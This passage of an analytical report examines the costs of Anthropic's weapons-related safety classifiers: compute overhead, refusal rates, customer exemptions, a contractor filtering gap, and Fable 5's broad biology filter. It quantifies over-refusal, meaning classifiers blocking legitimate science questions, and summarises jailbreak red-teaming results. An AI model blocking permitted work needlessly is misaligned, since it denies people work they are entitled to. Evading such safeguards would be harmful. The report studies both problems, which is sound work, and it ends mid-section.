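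The researchers did not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful. Every false positive is a flagged query, so at most 0.05 per cent of all queries were false positives. Anthropic describes this figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" even though it covers all queries, but the difference is probably small.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems as follows:

| System | Model guarded in the attack tests | Compute relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
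|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts against the final system, the lowest rate of the four systems, and five in 569,000 against the cascade. If the final system were no stronger than the cascade, testers would still have had about a 50 per cent chance of finding at most one. That chance would fall to about 12 per cent if it were no stronger than the older system. The results therefore don't prove that the final system is the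 strongest, but they give no sign that the savings in compute weakened it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against the cascade, with considerable effort.

### What 3.5 per cent and 1 per cent refer to

The 3.5 per cent in the table is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running Claude.

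The figure is consistent with the rest of the paper. The cascade used 27.8 per cent as much compute as the older system. Its second stage, which handled about 10 per cent of traffic, accounted for 23 per cent of that, or 6.4 per cent of the older system's compute. The probe replaces the first stage, uses almost no compute, and sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage instead of 10, which reduces the 6.4 per cent to 3.5.

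The paper's abstract gives a 40-fold reduction in compute, which Cunningham and colleagues measured from the exchange classifier, the system in the table that uses the most compute. Measured from the older pair of classifiers, which follow the first-generation design, the reduction is about 29-fold. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of the month's papers, states the baseline correctly. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* gives 40-fold as the reduction from "previous Constitutional Classifiers", which readers will probably take to mean the first generation.

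Multiplying the 3.5 per cent by the first generation's overhead of 23.7 per cent gives an estimated inference overhead of about 0.8 per cent for the new system, close to the "~1%" that Anthropic states. This agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because the two multiplied figures involve different versions of the older system. The 23.7 per cent is for a chemical-weapons filter, while the older system in the 2026 paper has rules on all CBRN weapons and a smaller output classifier.

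Anthropic's 1 per cent figure is also for traffic to the more expensive Claude Opus 4. At list prices, the first-generation filter would have added less than 5 per cent to that model's cost, so the second-generation system, at 3.5 per cent of the filter's cost, would add under 0.2 per cent. For the new system to add 1 per cent, the older one would have had to add nearly 30 per cent. Anthropic hasn't published how it calculated its figure. It may have used the real cost of the machines instead of list prices, or a mix of traffic with much longer inputs.

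Whichever method is right, the overhead is small. Even if the older classifiers had used as much compute as Claude itself, the new ones would add only 3.5 per cent to Claude's compute.

Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar result for a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that called in Gemini 2.5 Flash only when it was unsure. It made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Given the wide error bars, the difference in errors could be due to chance, but the saving was far too large to be. According to the paper, its findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

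### Did refusals really fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent?

Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05 per cent as substantially lower than the first generation's 0.38 per cent, and Anthropic calls the change an 87 per cent drop. *AI Safety at the Frontier* and United Nations University repeat the comparison, and the university presents 0.05 per cent as a false-positive rate.

But the 0.38 per cent figure is a share of conversations, while the 0.05 per cent figure is a share of queries. If conversations average five queries, flagging 0.05 per cent of queries could affect between 0.05 and 0.25 per cent of conversations, depending on how much the flags cluster in the same ones. With eight queries per conversation, the upper end would be 0.4 per cent, and there might be no fall. The 0.05 per cent figure, unlike the 0.38, includes requests that Claude would have refused anyway, so the new classifiers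 may cause extra refusals on fewer than one query in 2,000.

A better comparison is with the rebuilt older system, which has a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent in the paper's table. The drop from there to 0.050 per cent is about a third.

The older design refused much less in 2026 than in 2025, even though its rules now covered more kinds of weapon. The change of unit may explain part of the drop, and the thresholds probably explain another part. The allowance for refusals on WildChat shrank fivefold, from a rise of half a percentage point in 2025 to a rate of 0.1 per cent for the rebuilt system. The measured rate on Anthropic's traffic also shrank about fivefold, from 0.38 to 0.073. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from a decision to refuse less, which the researchers could have made without any of the new techniques.

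The final system uses the least compute of those in the table, an eighth of what the cascade uses, but its refusal rate is nearly two-fifths higher, at 0.050 per cent compared with 0.036. Differences in traffic may explain some of the increase. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from each system's first week on production traffic, but according to the main text, the 0.05 per cent comes from the month-long shadow deployment. The probe itself may also cause more false positives.

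### How an average can hide the scientists

In a test of benign scientific requests, the probe flagged more than the separate classifiers did, although Cunningham and colleagues had set each to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat. They give no figures for this test. They also don't report how often the combined system flags scientific requests, and this can't be inferred from the overall rate of 0.05 per cent.

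Suppose that 1 per cent of queries concern biology or chemistry, and that every flag falls on one of them. A million queries would then include 10,000 about science and 500 flags, so the classifiers would flag 5 per cent of the scientific queries. In general, if $r$ is the overall flag rate, $q$ the group's share of queries and $s$ the share of flags that fall on the group, the group's own flag rate is

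$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r\,s}{q}$$

The example is extreme because it assumes that $s$ is 1. For a more moderate estimate, the first generation's extra refusals were about nine times as common on chemistry questions as on general traffic, and the same ratio would put the new system's rate on such questions at about 0.45 per cent. A biologist who sends Claude 20 queries a day would get about one flag a day at 5 per cent and one about every eleven days at 0.45 per cent. Either rate is consistent with the published average. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), which tested a later model, found refusal rates on ordinary medical questions well above the average that Anthropic reports for all sessions.

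Later research helps explain why probes have trouble with scientific text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, found that probes of this type often react to a few technical terms, whatever the surrounding text is about. Cunningham and colleagues had already included plenty of harmless scientific text in their training data, but the false alarms persisted. He and colleagues therefore blame the training method, which lets a handful of high-scoring passages decide the result.

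They tested the method on open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, by measuring how well a probe could tell attacks from different kinds of harmless text. The score emphasizes performance at low false-positive rates, and 100 means perfect separation. With Anthropic's training method, the Llama probe scored 99.8 against MMLU exam questions, 83.7 against random everyday conversations outside chemistry, and only 63.9 against everyday conversations about chemistry. Testing a filter on textbook questions can therefore overstate how well it works, since people at work phrase things less tidily.

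He and colleagues then required eight passages to jointly support an alarm and penalised isolated spikes in harmless text. This raised the scores on both sets of everyday conversations by about four points, leaving the 20-point gap between them. The improved probe still did worse on long professional discussions full of technical terms, because a sustained conversation about pathogens can produce the same steady pattern as a conversation about planning an attack.

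In *The Entanglement Wall*, independent researcher Schwarz (2026) shows how bad the problem can get when a probe's training includes no such harmless examples. He trained simple probes on five open models with 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then tested them on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The probes caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. On a standard test for needless refusals, the same probes rarely blocked anything. Anthropic's probe had far better training data and a second classifier behind it, so these percentages don't apply to it. But the experiment does show that a low refusal rate on a general test doesn't guarantee a low rate for people who work close to a forbidden subject. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they separated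 harmful from legitimate requests on the three models he tested, which suggests that better examples can help.

The Google DeepMind study has the clearest measurements of this gap for a system close to real use. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier without a probe, wrongly flagged 0.3 and 14.1 per cent respectively, so the problem is not limited to probes. The gap arose partly because the researchers, when setting their thresholds, counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a legitimate security question. They considered an occasional mistake on the latter acceptable.

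## What Anthropic has disclosed about the live ASL-3 protections

Anthropic has published much less about the classifiers that have blocked users' answers since May 2025 than about the offline tests and the shadow deployment, which blocked none. When it launched the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, it described the extra compute they needed as "moderate" and gave no figure for false positives or delay. Its later figures mostly compare one version with another or describe a system that wasn't yet live. It hasn't published the cost of several other parts of ASL-3, such as monitoring and security.

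### The launch with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution. The model did clearly better than earlier models on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. But Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice, and said it might return to the lower standard if further tests showed that the model couldn't. Users of Opus 4 therefore had to work with a filter that might have been unnecessary.

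Besides the filter, Anthropic ran slower classifiers on past traffic, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and prepared to retrain the classifiers quickly when someone found a weakness. Separate security measures protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could run Claude without any filter.

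Anthropic described the blocked material as a narrow class of information. Its rules sorted requests into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and a middle group of uses that were relevant to weapons but could be permissible. Disputes with scientists would mostly involve the middle group, and the activation report doesn't explain how the classifiers should treat it.

A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), includes test results that suggest the filter blocked many legitimate science questions. Before launch, Anthropic ran candidate versions of the classifiers on two public sets of questions. They blocked 64.6 per cent of questions from WMDP, which uses related knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3 per cent of those from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic presented these results as evidence of good coverage, but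 noted that neither set includes the questions closest to its concerns and that the virology test leaves out some clearly hazardous information.

For a virologist, the same result means that the classifiers blocked nearly three-quarters of an exam in her subject. It doesn't show how often they would interrupt her work, because the exam questions are probably closer to weapons research than most of what she asks. Anthropic counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or Claude's answer.

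Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 protections to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, which could be read as requiring protection against every path to harm, however unlikely. Anthropic rejected that reading partly because very restrictive measures would have costs out of proportion to their benefits. It gave no figures for those costs, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

### Compute, false positives and delay

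Anthropic based the word "moderate" on tests it ran before the launch. The live classifiers were smaller than those in its public trial of February 2025. Estimates of the overhead of a first-generation filter on Opus 4 range from under 5 per cent, at list prices, to nearly 30 per cent, as implied by Anthropic's later figures, and "moderate" could describe either.

Anthropic set a lower target for false positives in the live system than in the public trial, and acknowledged that this might make the system easier to attack. It did not publish the target. In the activation report, Anthropic called false positives inevitable, but said it had reduced them significantly since the research phase and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also said its offline monitoring would let it measure the false-positive rate, so it has probably had a figure for live use since 2025.

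At launch, Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much the protections delay replies, so the only evidence is its design choices. In October 2024 it was already planning to check replies as Claude wrote them, which should keep the delay short.

### Retraining can bring false positives back

The safeguards report includes one experiment on how an urgent repair affects legitimate users. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests and divided them by date. It used a language model to write variations on the older half, then trained a new classifier on those variations. On the newer half, the share of successful attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two.

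The same retraining raised false positives on the biology questions in GPQA, the graduate-level exam, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought the new classifier was probably blocking general biology more often, and expected that extra training on harmless advanced biology would help. Without that training, each repair may block some answers that biologists would otherwise get, so a measured false-positive rate can soon be out of date. The experiment used research data, and its percentages are not rates for the live service.

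Anthropic expected to make such repairs regularly. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If one were available far more often, Anthropic would consider more burdensome remedies.

### Customers exempt from the classifiers

From the start, some customers could use Opus 4 without some of the classifier blocks. Anthropic offered this to organisations it already had a relationship with, after staff manually checked that they were legitimate, took basic security measures and had a record of following its usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt customers and could switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. It also paid outside firms to look for stolen access keys, since a key from an exempt laboratory would let a thief avoid the filter.

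An established drug company could meet these conditions more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a start-up. Anthropic didn't publish how many organisations applied, how many it approved or how long they waited.

Exemptions also make average refusal rates harder to interpret. If a few large laboratories account for a third of all flags and Anthropic exempts them, flags fall by a third, but the classifiers are no more accurate and a biologist without an exemption gets as many refusals as before.

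### Costs that Anthropic named but did not price

Security measures are the largest group without a published cost. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, some of which take up staff time with each use. To access the model's weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited period. Some software changes need additional reviews. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews and says the requirements haven't significantly slowed its engineers, but it gives no measurement.

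The only staffing figure Anthropic has disclosed is that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles in May 2025, compared with the 5 to 10 per cent its standard anticipated. This is a poor measure of the cost of ASL-3, since a company with valuable software would employ many of these people anyway. It also doesn't show how many researchers build and retrain the classifiers.

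Anthropic offered bug bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. A skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top reward works out at about $520 an hour. The launch documents don't give the total cost of the bounty programme, the cost of the firms that watch for jailbreaks, or the cost of computing power for offline monitoring. Offline monitoring could be expensive because Anthropic chose more powerful classifiers for it than for the live checks, but it could be cheap if Anthropic runs them on only a small part of the traffic.

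### Sonnet 4.5 and "a factor of ten"

Anthropic next reported on false positives in September 2025, in its launch post for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company said it had reduced them by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since it released Opus 4. It did not give the starting rate for either comparison.

The tenfold improvement was probably measured from the first generation's best-known figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals. A tenth of that is 0.038 percentage points, which would make the rate at the launch of Opus 4 about 0.076 per cent. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues reported refusal rates of 0.038 per cent for their single exchange classifier and 0.073 per cent for the older pair of classifiers. The figures are close enough to suggest that the launch post was describing these two designs. If so, the tenfold improvement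 mixes figures for conversations with figures for queries, as does the later claim of an 87 per cent drop.

Other starting points give very different results. A tenfold reduction from the improved CBRN filter's false-positive rate of 1.74 per cent would leave 0.17 per cent, more than four times as much. The halving since Opus 4 is a safer claim because Anthropic probably measured both rates the same way.

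Anthropic published absolute figures for the second generation in January 2026, but the flag rate of 0.05 per cent came from its shadow deployment. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic again measured live use, counting how often its broader biology filter sent a request to a weaker model.

### Refusal tests in system cards

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long technical document on the model's abilities and safety tests. The cards report how often the model refuses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. These refusal rates mainly reflect how Anthropic trained the model, so they are not the classifiers' false-positive rates.

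A test of the model alone can miss many refusals. On the everyday chemistry conversations from 2025, it would have missed nearly half. The prompts in system cards also cover many sensitive subjects besides biology, so a low average refusal rate is weak evidence that refusals are rare in virology.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. If Anthropic trains a new model to answer difficult biology questions that earlier models declined, the refusal rate in the system card falls. But the output classifier then has more long technical answers to check and may block some of them, which users also see as refusals. Falling refusal rates across system cards are therefore not evidence that the classifiers have become more accurate.

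### CB-1 and CB-2

CBRN-3, the threshold behind the 2025 filter, concerned novices. In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, much like CBRN-3, covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers help with new weapons for skilled, well-funded people. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, the reasoning is that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so Claude would add little, but it might help them create something new. Anthropic expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

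According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections continued to apply across Anthropic's models after the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The change added to the existing safeguards.

A filter has to block much more to keep a model from helping experts than to keep it from helping novices. A novice needs step-by-step instructions, which few legitimate users ask for. An expert may only need advice on which mutations help a virus spread, which is also an ordinary question in vaccine research or disease surveillance. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said the safeguards on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It considered those models far from able to help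 a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer give that assurance for its newest models, so it restricted "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries" on models such as Fable 5.

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the kind of request the wider filter has to handle. A user wanted help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The application gave a civilian purpose, but the request came from a military research facility, according to The Western Journal. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity from institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If most projects are harmless even in that group, a filter that judges only the text will block a lot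 of legitimate work.

Anthropic widened the filter without concluding that its models had crossed CB-2. On 26 May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, and according to thezvi the only test under the new wording is whether a model can replace scarce human experts. In June, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. thezvi criticises Anthropic for adjusting its thresholds, but thinks it responded to the risk itself by putting "draconian classifiers on everything biological". As with Opus 4, the filter restricts legitimate users to protect against a danger that Anthropic can't rule out, but this time it affects far more of them. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026 to let through more harmless requests, but still intended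 it to trigger on dual-use research.

### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

These costs arise only where the classifiers run. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the gap, and Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had hired these contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the novices that CB-1 covers.

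The cause was a software flag for Anthropic's internal use that turned off blocking and was set on the contractors' traffic. The flag also turned off logging, so nobody received a warning when the classifiers would have blocked something.

There is no sign that Anthropic left the classifiers off to save money. Constantin, thezvi and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) all describe the flag as the cause, and none of them reports that compute or refusals played a part. The saving was also probably small. The first-generation filter added 1.6 cents to an average Claude.ai exchange at list prices. If the contractors' exchanges were similarly long, filtering all 133 million would have cost about $2.1 million, or $42 per contractor. The live classifiers were smaller than the ones that price is based on, so the actual cost would probably have been lower.

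Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. According to Clubic, staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use. Because Sonnet 5 read only the human side of the conversations, it could have missed harmful answers to innocent-looking questions.

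The review gives a rough idea of how rare dangerous requests are. If a live classifier had fired on 0.05 per cent of the 133 million exchanges, it would have blocked about 66,500 of them. Even if all 1,197 transcripts had been real threats and each had contained several blocked exchanges, most of the blocked exchanges would have been outside those transcripts. However, contractors' conversations may differ from ordinary customers', and Sonnet 5 was screening only for high-risk content.

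Anthropic concluded that similar gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely to exist. It raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to "low but not negligible". The gaps also mean that the cost figures describe only filtered traffic, and Anthropic has not published what share of Claude's total traffic that is.

### Published and unpublished costs

| Cost | Latest figure | How Anthropic obtained it |
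|---|---|---|
| Extra compute for the classifiers | About 1% | Estimate for Opus 4 traffic, January 2026; method not published |
| Flags on general traffic | 0.05% of queries | Shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 |
| Blocks by Fable 5's broader biology filter | Frequency of fallbacks, and how it changed | Live traffic, 2026 |
| False positives on advanced biology questions | 21.5% of GPQA biology | Offline test of an experimental classifier, 2025 |
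| Blocks on virology exam questions | 72.3%, which Anthropic counted as coverage | Offline test before the launch of Opus 4 |
| Delay for users | Not published | |
| Offline monitoring | Not published | |
| Bug bounties | $1,500 to $26,000 per universal jailbreak; total not published | Programme terms, May 2025 |
| Firms that watch for jailbreaks and stolen keys | Not published | |
| Security controls | More than 100 controls; cost not published | Anthropic's own count, May 2025 |
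| Security staff | 5.2% of employees | Anthropic's own count, May 2025 |
| Staff who build and retrain the classifiers | Not published | |
| Vetting of exempt customers | Not published | |
| Filtering of contractors' traffic since April 2026 | Not published | |

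## Production figures from Claude Fable 5's broad biology filter

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Five months earlier the company had shown it could run a narrow weapons filter with little compute and few refusals. The new filter was much wider and affected biologists far more. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback to the older model, and in August it reported that a revision had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. These figures reflect real use more closely than any offline test, but neither measures how likely a biologist's question is to pass the filter.

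### Why Anthropic widened the filter

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become better at practical scientific work. It also worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, the concern behind its CB-2 threshold.

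Anthropic gave the example of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, which develops such viruses, supplied unpublished variants, and the models had to predict how each genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task. Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the test is only weak evidence that Fable 5 could help design a dangerous virus. But a request of this kind looks like ordinary gene-therapy research, so a filter for weapons instructions would let it through.

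Biologists lose access to the same abilities. Anthropic says its protein designers did parts of their drug-design work about ten times faster with Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Nine of the 14 proteins they worked on yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic is describing its own product, but if its account is even roughly right, a blocked question sets a drug researcher back far more in 2026 than it did in 2025.

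Anthropic knew the filter was too broad. It wrote at launch that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it added that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

According to this argument, without the broad filter, Fable 5 would not have been available that summer. Biologists would have been using an Opus model anyway, so they lost little from the filter, while programmers and analysts got the new model early. Anthropic had already ruled out a release with the old narrow filter as unsafe, so that option isn't part of the argument. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at "weeks or months", but the revised filter came a little over eight weeks after the launch, which fits the estimate.

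### More than 95 per cent of sessions

Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure combines three sets of classifiers, which cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

Anthropic published this figure, which it called "early data", on the day of the launch. The sessions must therefore have taken place before the general release, presumably among staff and customers with early access. The early testers Anthropic quotes include the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose employees probably have little reason to ask about viruses. The launch didn't quickly produce a better sample, because three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model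 didn't return until July.

Like the average from the shadow deployment, this one can hide how often scientists are affected. If 2 per cent of sessions involved biology and Fable 5 fell back in every one of them, the other 98 per cent could still have no fallback. Blocking nearly every biology session is close to what Anthropic intended at launch, and one outside tester found something similar. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

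Anthropic did not include a figure broken down by profession in the launch post, though one would settle the question. It also did not give the next best figure, the share of biology sessions with a fallback.

The "less than 5 per cent" figure for Fable 5 counts sessions, while the 0.05 per cent flag rate from the shadow deployment counts queries, so the up to hundredfold difference between them does not measure how much more intrusive the filter became. If each session has 20 queries, flags on 0.05 per cent of queries affect at most 1 per cent of sessions. If the true figure for Fable 5 was near 5 per cent, the increase was at least fivefold. The increase could be smaller, because "less than 5 per cent" is only an upper limit and includes flags from the classifiers for cybersecurity and distillation.

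### What a user loses in a fallback

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, which must be true for most questions. But Anthropic also chose Opus as the fallback because it is weaker at dangerous work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A scientist with an equally difficult but legitimate request will probably get a worse answer too.

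In a blind comparison reported in the launch post, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so by this measure a molecular biologist whose request for ideas goes to Opus would get the less promising answer about four times in five. The judges worked for Anthropic, and their preferences don't show how many of the hypotheses were correct. The difference between the two models may be negligible for someone who wants a blood test explained.

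Another way to measure the loss is to run the same test on a model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of an updated version, reports this comparison for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to the cybersecurity safeguards reducing performance on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

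The gap combines two things, how often the model falls back and how much it loses each time:

$$\text{gap} = f\,(p_{\text{Fable}} - p_{\text{Opus}})$$

Here $f$ is the share of tasks that go to Opus, and the two values of $p$ are the models' success rates on those tasks. A gap of 5.1 points could mean that a tenth of the tasks went to Opus and the success rate on them dropped by 51 points, or that a quarter went to Opus and the rate dropped by about 20. The difference matters to a programmer whose work resembles the blocked tasks. We can't tell which it was from the published scores, and some of the gap may be chance.

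For biology, the gap in such a test can be close to zero even when the filter blocks most professional research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out research tasks by itself. The standard error in Anthropic's earlier runs of this test was about four points, so the difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Few of the tasks probably fall in the blocked areas, which makes $f$ very small.

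### The August revision

In the weeks before 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. By this time Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

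In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent across the company's products. Anthropic expected the most improvement in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and said that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter had previously blocked so many of these questions that it became a running joke. Some users reported that their sessions stopped mid-task.

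Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it would give scientists access through a verification programme.

The 85 per cent figure is the fall in the number of fallbacks, not a false-positive rate, and the fall can differ greatly between groups. Suppose people ask 1,000 biology questions in a day, 900 from patients and students and 100 from virologists, and the launch filter blocks them all. If the revised filter blocks 50 of the questions from patients and students and all 100 from virologists, total blocks have fallen by 85 per cent. Patients and students now have about 6 per cent of their questions blocked, while virologists still have all of theirs blocked.

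Anthropic's descriptions of this filter allow a rough estimate of the share of biology questions it blocked at launch. In August the company said it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". If that means 90 to 100 per cent, an 85 per cent reduction leaves about 14 or 15 per cent blocked, or one biology question in seven. In June Anthropic had said only that "most requests" would fall back. If "most" meant 60 per cent, the revised filter would still block 9 per cent. The estimate assumes that people kept asking the same questions, but some biologists had probably given up on Fable 5 and may have returned after the update with harder ones.

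The rate of 9 to 15 per cent is the closest published figure to a false-positive rate for biology, since very few of the people asking can have had weapons in mind. It is 180 to 300 times the 0.05 per cent flag rate for general traffic in the shadow deployment. The two rates cover different groups of questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much more a broad filter affects people who work in the filtered subject.

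In the revision, Anthropic decided to allow more harmless questions that it had previously blocked as a safety margin. It also says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The 85 per cent figure doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

The description of the 85 per cent figure also changed within a month. In August it was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September Anthropic wrote that the safeguards fired 85 per cent less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shortened this to 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, which could lead a virologist to expect the same reduction for research questions. If the September description is correct, the reduction across all biology questions was probably smaller,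 because research questions still triggered the filter.

### How much of the problem was biology

A footnote to the August announcement reportedly gives the change in total fallbacks, across all subjects, for four products. The total fell by 67 per cent on Claude.ai, 55 per cent on Cowork (an assistant for office work), 17 per cent on Claude Code (a programming tool) and 7 per cent on the Claude Platform, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

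These figures make it possible to estimate how many of the fallbacks had been about biology. Let biology's share of all fallbacks before the revision be $b$. If biology fallbacks fall by 85 per cent and all others stay the same, the total falls by $0.85\,b$, so

$$b = \frac{\text{fall in all fallbacks}}{0.85}$$

The last column of the table applies the same assumption to the fallbacks that remained.

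| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's estimated share before | Biology's estimated share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

Nearly four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai had been about biology, which is plausible because the general public asks about health there. Most of the fallbacks programmers saw had another cause, probably the cybersecurity classifiers. A developer on the Claude Platform would hardly have noticed the August revision.

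The estimate assumes that only biology fallbacks changed. If Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity filter in those weeks, or if users learned to avoid it, the method counts some of the resulting drop as a drop in biology fallbacks. The estimate also assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85 per cent on every product, but Anthropic gave that figure for all products combined. Programs that laboratories build on the Claude Platform may well send more research questions than the public does, and those questions stayed blocked. If biology fallbacks on the platform fell by only 40 per cent, their earlier share there was about 18 per cent, not 8.

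Even if the 85 per cent is wrong for a particular product, the fall in total fallbacks gives a minimum for biology's share. Biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so if the other fallbacks didn't change, biology's share was at least as large as the percentage fall in the total. On Claude.ai, that means at least 67 per cent of fallbacks were about biology.

None of these shares indicates how often a biologist was blocked, because biologists are probably a small minority of each product's users.

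### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

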